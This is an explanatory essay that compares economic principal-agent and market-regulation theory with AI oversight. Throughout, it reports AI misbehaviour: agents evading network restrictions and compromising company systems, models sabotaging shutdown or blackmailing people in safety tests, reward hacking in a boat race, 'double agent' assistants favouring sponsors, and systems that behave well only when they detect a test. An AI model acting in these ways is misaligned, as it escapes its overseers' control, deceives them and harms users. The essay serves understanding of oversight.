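# Comparing market regulation with AI oversight to find shared control problems

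## What is compared when AI oversight is likened to market regulation

Market regulation consists of the rules, supervisors and contracts that governments and owners use to try to keep firms, banks and traders serving purposes the owners or the public would accept. AI oversight is the newer attempt to do the same for AI systems and the companies that train them. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to compare the two because in both fields someone delegates a task and cannot see everything done to carry it out.

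A bank supervisor can read a bank's returns and question its managers, but the bank holds many thousands of positions, and the people who took them know more about them than she does. A developer (a company that trains AI models) has a similar problem with its own product. Its engineers can log every word a model produces and read every number inside it, and still be unable to explain why it acted as it did. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (software systems that act by themselves) got round network restrictions during training and testing at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

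The bank supervisor and the AI developer's engineers both have the power to step in, but they lack the knowledge to judge when they should. Someone at the bank usually knows what the supervisor doesn't, but there may be nobody at the AI developer who knows what the engineers don't.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Regulators have learned a good deal from markets about institutional control but very little about technical control. This difference matters when someone proposes applying a market rule to AI.

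### The economic terms

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives a classic definition of delegation, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. A shareholder is a principal, and the manager who runs her company is an agent. If both look after their own interests, the manager will sometimes make decisions the shareholder would not have made. She can pay for monitoring, and he can spend money on guarantees of his good conduct, but some loss will usually remain. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these two expenses and the remaining loss "agency costs".

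An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the least he would have accepted, because the principal cannot monitor him perfectly. For example, a salesman whom nobody watches on the road may need a large bonus to keep him working, and on average he then earns more than it would have taken to hire him. Economists can calculate the rent in simple models. Unlike spending on monitoring, which uses up resources, a rent moves money from one party to the other.

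Two kinds of ignorance cause most of the trouble. Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does after they make a bargain, as with an employee who slacks off when the boss is out. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out how an employer should respond. According to Social Science Space, an employer who could monitor perfectly would simply reward work and punish shirking, but often she can pay only for results. Adverse selection arises before the bargain, when one side knows something about itself or its goods that the other cannot check. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the standard example of the used car. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling, and the average car on offer gets worse.

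*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) adds non-verifiability, which means that both parties may see what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator. This is one reason people write incomplete contracts, which do not cover every circumstance.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Factory smoke is the textbook case. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) gives a financial example, in which many institutions depend on the same model vendors, cloud providers or data pipelines, and a single operational failure could disrupt them all at once. Their customers would suffer despite having no say in the choice of vendor.

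The remaining terms come from machine learning. A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, such as one point for each program that passes its tests. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people want to achieve, as passed tests stand in for software that works. LaCroix gives predictive policing as an example of a bad proxy. On a charitable reading, its purpose is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which reflect where police were more than where crimes happened. It sends more officers to places with many arrests, the officers make more arrests there, and the next version of the software learns from those arrests.

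### Three comparisons under one name

People who liken AI oversight to market regulation may have any of three relationships in mind, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

| Comparison | Who controls | Whom or what they try to control | Market counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system as an agent | Its designer or user | One AI system | An owner and a manager |
| The developer as a regulated firm | The state | A company that trains AI models | A supervisor and a bank |
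| Many AI systems as a market | Whoever sets the rules of dealing; nobody controls the outcome directly | AI agents that trade, bargain or compete | An exchange and its traders |

Rauba and colleagues want researchers to treat AI systems as agents in the full economic sense, and they give reasons why a principal, the party that delegates a task, cannot observe a language model at work. The model takes in a limited stretch of text at a time, and the principal does not know what it has read unless someone passes it on. Anyone with access can read the model's parameters, but it is very hard to reconstruct the model's computation from them. A model typically composes its explanation for a decision afterward, and the steps that led to the decision may stay hidden. The principal can also be an AI agent that splits a job among several others and combines their answers, and it then has the same difficulty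 observing them.

LaCroix sees an important difference between human agents and AI systems. A human agent already has wishes of his own, whereas an AI system, on LaCroix's account, has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed. A conflict of goals then arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had explicitly given them, and to simulated settings in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Those results suggest that "programmed" is too strong a word, although behavior in a staged scenario is weak evidence that a model has settled wishes.

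The two papers also differ on when a problem exists. Rauba and colleagues say it requires both hidden information and conflicting goals, because hidden information does no harm if the agent wants what the principal wants and reports truthfully. LaCroix says either one is enough, since an agent with exactly the right goal may still do the wrong thing inadvertently. It matters which view is right about a given system, because bonuses and penalties can change the behavior of an agent that has different goals but do little for one that is mistaken.

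Another point of comparison is whose interests an AI agent serves. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) observe that the person who uses an AI agent has seldom built it. The model provider, the platform or an advertiser may have shaped what it pursues, and Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals". They borrow the term "double agents" for AI agents that seem to serve the user while quietly favouring somebody else, such as a shopping assistant that leans towards a sponsor's goods. Search engines and social media raised this worry long ago. Stocker and Lehr think it is more serious with AI agents because people will work with them more closely and may wrongly believe that they alone control them. Skilled users with their own data can protect themselves to some extent by customising a system, while others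 take what the platform supplies. Users also come to rely more on an agent that serves them well, so they are harmed more if it later favours somebody else.

LaCroix goes further and counts everyone a system affects as a possible principal, including people who never used it. This has a moral point, but it blurs a useful economic distinction. The residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood delegated nothing to the policing software. They suffer an externality, and a better contract between the police and the software company would not necessarily help them, since they are not a party to it.

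If the developer is the regulated firm, the state is the principal. Stocker and Lehr treat this as an ordinary case of the same framework, in which the state pursues social welfare but depends on firms that pursue profit. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, bases a whole scheme on this relationship, adapting for AI developers the rules that bank regulators adopted after the 2008 crisis. But Jensen and Meckling wrote that a firm is a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and that its "behaviour" is more like a market's than a person's. Saying that a developer "wants" something is therefore shorthand for the outcome of bargaining among executives, engineers and investors, and a rule may change the incentives of some of them but not others.

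A regulator also inherits the developer's difficulty in understanding its models, because a developer can report only what it knows. OpenAI's engineers could not have explained in May what they first understood in July, even if a disclosure rule had required it, though a rule might have required them to report the unusual traffic so that someone else could examine it. A bank supervisor has less of this problem, at least when the trader who took a position understands it.

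Groups of AI systems that deal with one another are compared to a market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) models them as a labour market in which clients cannot observe how well each AI agent can do each task. This hurts new agents most, because no client has experience with them yet. Reputation gives clients some of the information they cannot get by inspection. The paper is more cautious about moral hazard, since researchers still dispute whether an AI system can cheat for its own gain.

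Stocker and Lehr ask what happens when consumers' buying bots meet sellers' bots. The cost of finding and closing a deal might fall for both sides. But one-to-one haggling might also replace prices set by many buyers and sellers, which would favor the party with the better bot. People would then spend money on bargaining strength that produces nothing, and those with more computing power and data would win more often. Advertisers, who now pay for human attention on websites, might shift their budgets to AI development and buy influence there. These possibilities are conjecture from economic theory, and Stocker and Lehr acknowledge that nobody can forecast the outcomes reliably. They conclude that governance needs measurements of what AI agents agree to and on whose behalf.

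Even if every AI agent in such a market served its user faithfully, outsiders could still lose. Aligning each agent more closely with its user would not prevent that.

### How an argument by analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the form of an argument by analogy. A familiar domain, the source, resembles a less familiar one, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. John Maynard Keynes classified the material of such arguments in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed the analysis in the 1960s. The known similarities are called the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source whose counterpart in the target is not yet known to hold or fail, and any new conclusion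 has to come from there.

The positive analogy between banks and AI developers includes an outside supervisor who knows less than the firm. Mehta also acknowledges a negative analogy. AI capabilities do not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and nobody continuously reprices a developer's risk as a bank's counterparties do. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. The neutral analogy includes Mehta's proposal that safety requirements should tighten whenever capabilities surge, as capital requirements tighten in a lending boom. No regulator has tried this, so it is unknown whether it would slow a race between developers.

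The strength of an argument from analogy can't be measured by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows this with an example about swans. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

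Hesse therefore required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the feature being carried over, and she rejected an analogy if the target lacked an essential property of the source. Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too strict, because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. The lack of a central bank, for instance, is a serious problem for a scheme that tolerates occasional failures, but it hardly matters for a rule that makes developers report them. Bartha's own test requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result, and no known difference in the target that breaks this connection.

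Performance pay shows how a control problem may carry over from markets to AI while its remedy needs a separate argument. A bonus motivates an unwatched salesman because he dislikes effort, wants money and can foresee that sales will earn it. His hidden effort has an obvious counterpart in AI, but his desire for money does not. A reward function changes the system it scores, whereas a bonus pays the salesman without changing him.

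An analogy can also be useful without proving anything. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed from this similarity that meperidine might also relieve pain, but the evidence that it did came from tests on animals and then on people. Nineteenth-century physicists had less success with the analogy that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They used it for years to search for patterns in spectral lines, until quantum theory explained the lines quite differently.

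Hesse thought one of the main uses of analogy was to suggest new hypotheses, because we know more about the familiar thing than about the thing we are trying to understand (quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*). Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* likewise separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Most work that likens AI systems to firms or markets supplies concepts and hypotheses. A record of banks evading a rule is good evidence about banks and a reason to check whether AI developers do the same, but evidence about the developers has to come from studying them.

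### Four questions for each comparison

Anyone who bases policy on a comparison between market regulation and AI oversight must first establish what the controller cannot observe, how control fails as a result, what remedy markets use, and whether the conditions that remedy depends on hold for AI.

*Beyond Training* (2026) asks the last of these questions about money laundering, as a model for overseeing AI systems in use. A government cannot see the purpose of most payments, so criminals can pass their money off as honest. Governments therefore require banks to identify their customers and monitor transactions. *Beyond Training* finds that such checks are feasible on a large scale if it is clear who the intermediaries are, and notes that scholars have already proposed similar ones for companies that rent out computing power. But launderers can also go abroad, or use cryptocurrency or informal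 transfer networks. The checks still work only because governments built the Financial Action Task Force, an international standard-setter, and a network through which national financial intelligence units cooperate. AI use has clear intermediaries only in some cases. A cloud company can ask who its customers are, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines does not go through such a company. AI oversight would also need an international body of similar reach, which it does not yet have.

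## Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

A contract is the simplest tool a principal has for controlling an agent, and it nearly always leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who promises $200 if a farmer delivers 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Read literally, the agreement requires the farmer to deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten, though neither of them meant this.

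Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compare the pea buyer to the designer of an AI system, who also leaves things out when writing a reward function. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race, which OpenAI's researchers had not foreseen.

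### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Economists call the ideal agreement a complete contingent contract. It is enforceable and sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, meaning every combination of circumstances that could affect the bargain. If someone could write such a contract, the agent would always do best for himself by doing what the principal wanted.

A reward function has the same form, since it assigns a value to every combination of state and action. A contract with no hurricane clause leaves the matter for the parties or a judge to settle, but a reward function returns a number even for outcomes it doesn't mention. If it has no term for finishing the race, it assigns finishing a value of zero.

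Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons why contracts fall short of the ideal, and match them with reasons why designers misspecify rewards.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties cannot think of every contingency | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Cost | More thought and drafting would cost too much | More design and engineering would cost too much |
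| Terms nobody can apply | Nobody can describe the event clearly, or prove it to a court | No known technique can teach the system this reward |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to adjust the reward later |
| Completion by a third party | A court will settle the point if there is a dispute | Somebody else will settle the point later |
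| Strategic behaviour | A party hides information or keeps a term vague | The designer hides information from the system, or an advanced system tries to preserve its reward |

The peas example belongs in more than one row. Farmers know that storms destroy crops, so the parties probably left out the hurricane to save on drafting. Rottenness is harder to write into the contract, because the parties would have to describe how bad the peas may be in words that a court could apply. The boat race is a case of limited foresight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use driving as an example of a reward that nobody can implement well. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is difficult.

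The match is weakest in the last row. A seller may keep quiet about a likely problem because raising it would lower the price, but designers do not bargain with their systems, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. Their nearest current example is a training method that hides from a neural network whether its data came from a simulation or the real world, which improves its performance on real data. The designer conceals information to make the system work better, whereas the seller does so to gain at the buyer's expense.

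They conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue this from the structure of the problem and did not measure how often misspecification happens. The argument is most convincing for limited foresight, because the number of possible circumstances is the same whether a human or a machine carries out the instructions. It is less convincing for closed tasks such as Go, where a reward for winning leaves out very little because the rules settle what counts as a win. Shopping, driving and moving furniture have no rules that settle what counts as success.

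### Designing for the gaps

If nobody can write a complete reward, designers have to plan for an incomplete one. They can release a system now and revise its reward as they learn more, or they can wait. The better choice depends on how much harm the system could do before they revise its reward.

When the action agreed in a human contract turns out to be wrong, the principal usually has to pay the agent to accept a new contract, and the old contract sets the terms on which they bargain. Developers do not pay today's models to accept a new reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a powerful future system might need a similar buyout. They advise designers to choose the initial reward with later changes in mind. In theoretical work, Hadfield-Menell and others suggest building a system that is uncertain about its reward, because it would then have a reason to treat human correction as useful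 information.

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose because they expect a judge to fill them later. The judge will know what happened, which the parties could only guess at when they wrote the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this option for AI but do not say who the judge would be or whether robots would need specialised legal institutions.

Somebody must also have the right to decide what happens when a contract gives no answer. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect that profit. If that party is the agent, it may be best to sell him the firm, so that he bears the consequences of his decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to software that tags photographs on a social network. They suggest rewarding the software for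 its tags and also for the size of the network, advertising revenue, recruitment and the absence of bad press. They note that Google was probably harmed on all of these measures when its software tagged Black people as gorillas.

But a human owner bears the consequences of his decisions without anyone listing them for him. The designer of the photo software has to choose and measure each one, so the gaps return. Economists' multitask models also show that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure.

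Control rights can also affect what an agent learns. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. An employee has less reason to investigate his options if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule him, so a boss may sometimes gain by staying ignorant. This reasoning applies to AI oversight only if the system anticipates being overruled. In that case, overseers would face a conflict, because they need information to intervene at all.

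### Whether an AI system has interests of its own

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the most obvious objection to their own analogy: if an AI system gets its goal from its designer, the two should not have conflicting goals. The objection rests on a difference between human agents and AI systems that LaCroix also sees.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) argues that a conflict begins once training uses a stated reward that differs from what people value. The paper calls a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its stated reward even when this reduces value for humans. A "strongly strategic" system would go further and might rewrite its own reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The paper describes its lessons for strongly strategic systems as speculative, because nobody knew at the time how such systems would develop, or whether they would.

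The boat in the racing game is weakly strategic by this definition. In game theory, though, a strategic player usually means one who chooses based on what they expect others to do. The boat's software took no account of the designers, and its score for circling did not depend on what they did. The definition therefore requires only a conflict over payoffs, not strategic behavior in the usual sense.

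This affects which economic results carry over to current systems. The multitask result applies to any agent that responds to rewards, but signalling requires an agent with foresight. In Michael Spence's model, employers pay educated workers more, and able workers get an education because it is easier for them than for others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might similarly signal good alignment, since a misaligned system loses more by being corrected. They add that a misaligned system could cheat by asking only about matters on which it has little to lose. The boat lacks the foresight to signal or to cheat in this way.

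The reply also assumes that a system pursues the reward its designer stated. Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook. They accept that AI agents optimise something but say that we cannot be sure what. In one experiment they cite, after researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. A gap in the wording of the reward does not explain this. The reward can differ from what the designer wants, and what the model learns can also differ from the reward. Better drafting helps only with the first problem.

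So an AI system may be more like a human agent than the 2018 reply requires, because it can have dispositions that nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh also report safety tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Such acts define a strongly strategic system, but these tests were as artificial as the ones Rauba and colleagues cite. Hadfield and Koh also cite work that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences.

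### How norms and law fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main proposal from legal scholarship. Legal scholars pointed out to economists that contracts rely on courts, customs and shared norms to supply terms the parties never wrote.

Suppose a mover earns $1 for each box she carries across a room. A vase now stands in her path, and her contract doesn't mention it because it wasn't there when she signed. Walking around it means carrying five fewer boxes that day, so under the contract she loses $5 and gains nothing by sparing it. She still walks around it, because her employer might charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Her real reward is the written pay minus the sanctions she expects, and the sanctions for breaking the vase outweigh the $5. A robot that earns one point per box and loses none for breakages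 will take the direct path and break the vase, because its reward includes no such sanctions.

Implied terms protect the mover too. If her employer locks her out, she does not have to finish the job.

A rule such as "avoid breaking things" would not be enough for the robot. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want designers to build systems that predict what a community would condemn in the circumstances and count that condemnation against an action. This is different from learning one person's preferences. A human mover whose employer doesn't care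 about the vase still has to consider how other people would judge her.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concedes that fines and dismissal are difficult to transfer to AI, and relies instead on the fact that humans also punish themselves. Adam Smith described people judging their own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and children understand between the ages of two and three that rules can depend on context. To make an AI system punish itself in a similar way, a designer would have to give it some counterpart to shame.

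This changes the remedy more than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield allow. Other people impose the mover's penalty, and her employer cannot remove it. The robot's designer would have to write its penalty into the reward function and decide whose condemnation counts and how heavily. The designer could get either decision wrong and misspecify the reward again. The community could still sanction the company that deployed the robot, as far as agency law allows.

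*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that developers who teach norms by scoring behaviour cannot tell a system that follows a norm from one that follows it only when it detects a test. Training may then favour systems that are better at passing tests. The paper proposes removing forbidden actions from the system's options where designers can state them clearly, and keeping training and oversight for the vaguer cases. This would work for a rule against deleting backups but would not help much with vaguer norms, such as being careful around vases.

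### Later versions of the idea

Hadfield and Koh treat it as inevitable that an AI agent's choices will differ from what people want, but they treat how the agent handles this gap as a design choice. For example, an agent that buys groceries can guess what its user would have wanted, or it can stop and ask. If such agents guess wrong, they may harm people other than their users, because prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say prices will not be distorted in this way if each consumer has little effect on them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. But the errors do not cancel out if many agents lean towards the same marketplace.

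Hadfield and Koh also ask whether AI agents inside a firm could work together under relational contracts. These are informal agreements that hold because each side values future dealings and shared norms fill the gaps. Among people, money usually makes such agreements efficient, because one side can compensate the other when plans change. An AI agent trained to maximise the number of customers served has no use for money, so Hadfield and Koh suggest that people might have to build a substitute, such as a system of records.

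Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the contract to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Hadfield is one of the co-authors. They define a contract as an action together with a reward function, which scores each pair of prompt and response. Developers commonly build that function from human comparisons. Evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and the developer fits a reward *r* so that

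P(response 1 preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

If response 1 scores one point higher than response 2, for instance, evaluators should prefer it about 73% of the time. The fitted function also scores responses that nobody compared, and it may have been fitted to the wrong pattern in the comparisons. Stanczak and colleagues mention models that write long answers because length raises the score even when it does not help the user.

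The contract analogy fits less well when they describe a user as offering the contract with a prompt and the model as accepting or rejecting it. They count a model's failure to converge on the desired output as a rejection, but a model that fails to learn has not made a decision, unlike a mover who turns down a job. The developer also applies the reward during training, before the user writes the prompt.

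Stanczak and colleagues look to social norms, welfare economics and law for ways to fill the gaps. Their legal examples include constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) considers such static documents insufficient because norms change. Stanczak and colleagues are also concerned about changing norms, and point out that an LLM trained mainly on pre-pandemic text might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

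Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally. People disagree about what the contract should contain, and some have more power over it than others. The metaphor can obscure this by suggesting that alignment is a deal between two clear parties and that experts only need to complete the text. Stanczak and colleagues want affected communities to help decide what models should optimise. This is a better way to settle whose condemnation counts than leaving it to the designer, but communities also disagree, and the proposal deliberately omits the technical details, which are left to others.

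Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell return to the missing judge in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define "normative competence" as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. They call for institutions that can quickly give AI agents usable information about what a community permits.

### Whether current models infer unstated terms

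*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predicted everyday norms in the United States better than nearly all individual humans did. Models do less well across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases its conclusion on ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimate how much people punish and intervene. An AI system that relied on these predictions might infer implied terms that a community would not enforce.

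A model may also know a norm but fail to act on it during a task. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as AI agents on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent must switch to mono sound so that each person hears more than half of the stereo recording, centre the balance, which leans to one side, and restart the podcast, because changing the sound setting pauses it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Models often acted without checking settings they could have looked up.

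The figure understates what those models could do in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every task that all the leading models passed, and they did not let the AI agents ask questions. The models are also about a year old. *SynthDCB* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate devices, includes a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's success rate fell 36.3 percentage points, from about 81% to about 45%, when the instructions left more details unstated. It still met many of the individual requirements, and a person might also have failed to guess some of the unstated ones.

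A model can also get the right answer without noticing the unstated requirement. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that a model that always recommends driving would pass this test. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement, as changing the errand from washing the car to buying a gift card would. Their measure, selectivity, is the rate at which a model respects the requirement when it applies minus the rate at which it respects the requirement when it does not apply.

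Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement in every case where it applied and in 18% of cases where it did not, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, but this score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.88. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, as if the mover walked around a vase that was not there. But the requirements mostly concern practical facts, such as where the car is, so the experiment does not test whether models can predict a community's sanctions.

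*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also co-authored, comes closest to testing the 2018 proposal. Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer, a small language model, into a group of AI agents that discuss exam questions. The group has a rule that the newcomer does not know, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response" and withhold reasoning that would have helped it answer. Wynn and colleagues invented or adapted 48 such rules so that a model could not rely on remembering them from its training.

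Newcomers given only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when they used a leading model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped considerably. But when individual members also had harmless habits of their own, the newcomers copied those along with the rule. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and added habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room for the answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying, and the strongest model's accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half.

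The rules were deliberately arbitrary, and a model might do better with a norm that has an obvious reason, such as not breaking other people's vases. The newcomer also had to learn by watching and taking part, whereas a person who kept getting "No response" would probably have asked someone what she was doing wrong.

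## Pay for measured results and reward hacking

A principal who cannot write down everything she wants will often pay for the part she can measure. A school board may want children to be curious and to write clearly, but a standardised test measures basic skills. If the board ties pay to test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this case to help explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

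Developers make a similar choice when they train a model on tasks that a program can score, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The model may then learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a human version in a footnote. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her own rating.

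### The multitask model

Earlier economic models usually gave the agent one task, so the main question was how hard he would work at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give him several. He decides how much effort to put into each, and the effort is a burden to him. The principal benefits from all of his efforts but measures only some of them. She pays him a fixed sum plus a commission on each measure.

Suppose how burdensome the agent finds his work depends only on his total hours. He will then spend each hour on whichever of two tasks earns him more, and will do both only if an hour on either earns the same. If the principal cannot measure the second task, an hour on it earns him nothing extra, so she can get him to do both only by paying nothing extra for the first.

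For example, a programmer has 10 hours to divide between writing code, which his employer can measure, and checking it for security flaws, which she can't. The result is worth the hours spent on coding multiplied by the hours spent on checking. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If she pays him for code alone, he spends all his time on it and the result is worth 10 × 0 = 0. If she pays a flat wage and he willingly works 8 hours, split evenly as she asks, the result is worth 4 × 4 = 16. No available payment scheme will get her 25.

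Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that a fixed wage is best if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. If the result were instead worth the sum of the hours, the programmer's employer would do better with paying for code, which would give her 10, than with a flat wage, which would give her 8.

The result also depends on the programmer being willing to work 8 hours without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need bonuses only to go beyond it. A programmer who did nothing without a bonus would produce 0 on a flat wage too.

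They also allow for tasks that help each other. If the measure of the first task contains no error, and the optimal plan includes some effort on both tasks, the best commission on the first is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the commission should be lower, perhaps even negative. If teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, C₁₂ is negative and the board should pay more for grammar scores. Training on software tests could likewise weaken security or improve it, and only experiments can show which.

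Builders' contracts fit the theory fairly well. Homeowners hate delays, but their contracts with builders seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, whereas commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom say this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. They acknowledge that the difference could also plausibly arise because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the clause.

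*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI and calls the metric in AI "uniquely transparent". A developer can read a scoring program and see which qualities it ignores, while a school board may have little idea which lessons raise scores. This advantage is smaller when the reward is a neural network fitted to human judgements. A developer who knows that a program ignores security also still needs a way to measure it.

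### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a related conclusion in 1975 from British attempts to control the money supply. Past data had shown a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and how much money people and firms held, so officials expected to control the amount of money by changing interest rates. After reforms in 1971, banks competed for large deposits by raising the rates they offered, and the old relationship broke down. Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

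Goodhart's law and the multitask result are easy to confuse. The banks were pursuing their ordinary business under new rules, and nobody was paying them to hit a figure for the money supply, but officials could no longer learn from that figure what they had learned before. In the multitask model, the measure can remain perfectly accurate. The programmer who spends ten hours on code produces ten hours' worth of code, but his employer loses out because he skipped the security check, and a more accurate count of his code would not help her.

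In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people call Goodhart's law, all of which can occur in schools. A head teacher who hires the teachers with the best test results will get some who were merely lucky (regressional). Drilling may help pupils in ordinary amounts but harm them when it takes up the whole day (extremal). A minister who notices that good schools have large libraries may buy books for every school and find that the books weren't what made those schools good (causal). The teacher in Greenville had her own reasons for raising the scores (adversarial). Averaging results over several years would reduce the role of luck in hiring but would do little about the teacher in Greenville.

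### Optimising an incomplete proxy

The programmer on commission neglects security, but the worst he does is spend no time on it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad things can get when a machine maximizes a proxy that is its only connection to what people want.

In their model, people care about several features of the world and want more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point nobody can have more of one without giving up some of another. A human gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the robot increases the proxy as far as the resources allow.

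Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. The true value is the sum of all four scores, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100.

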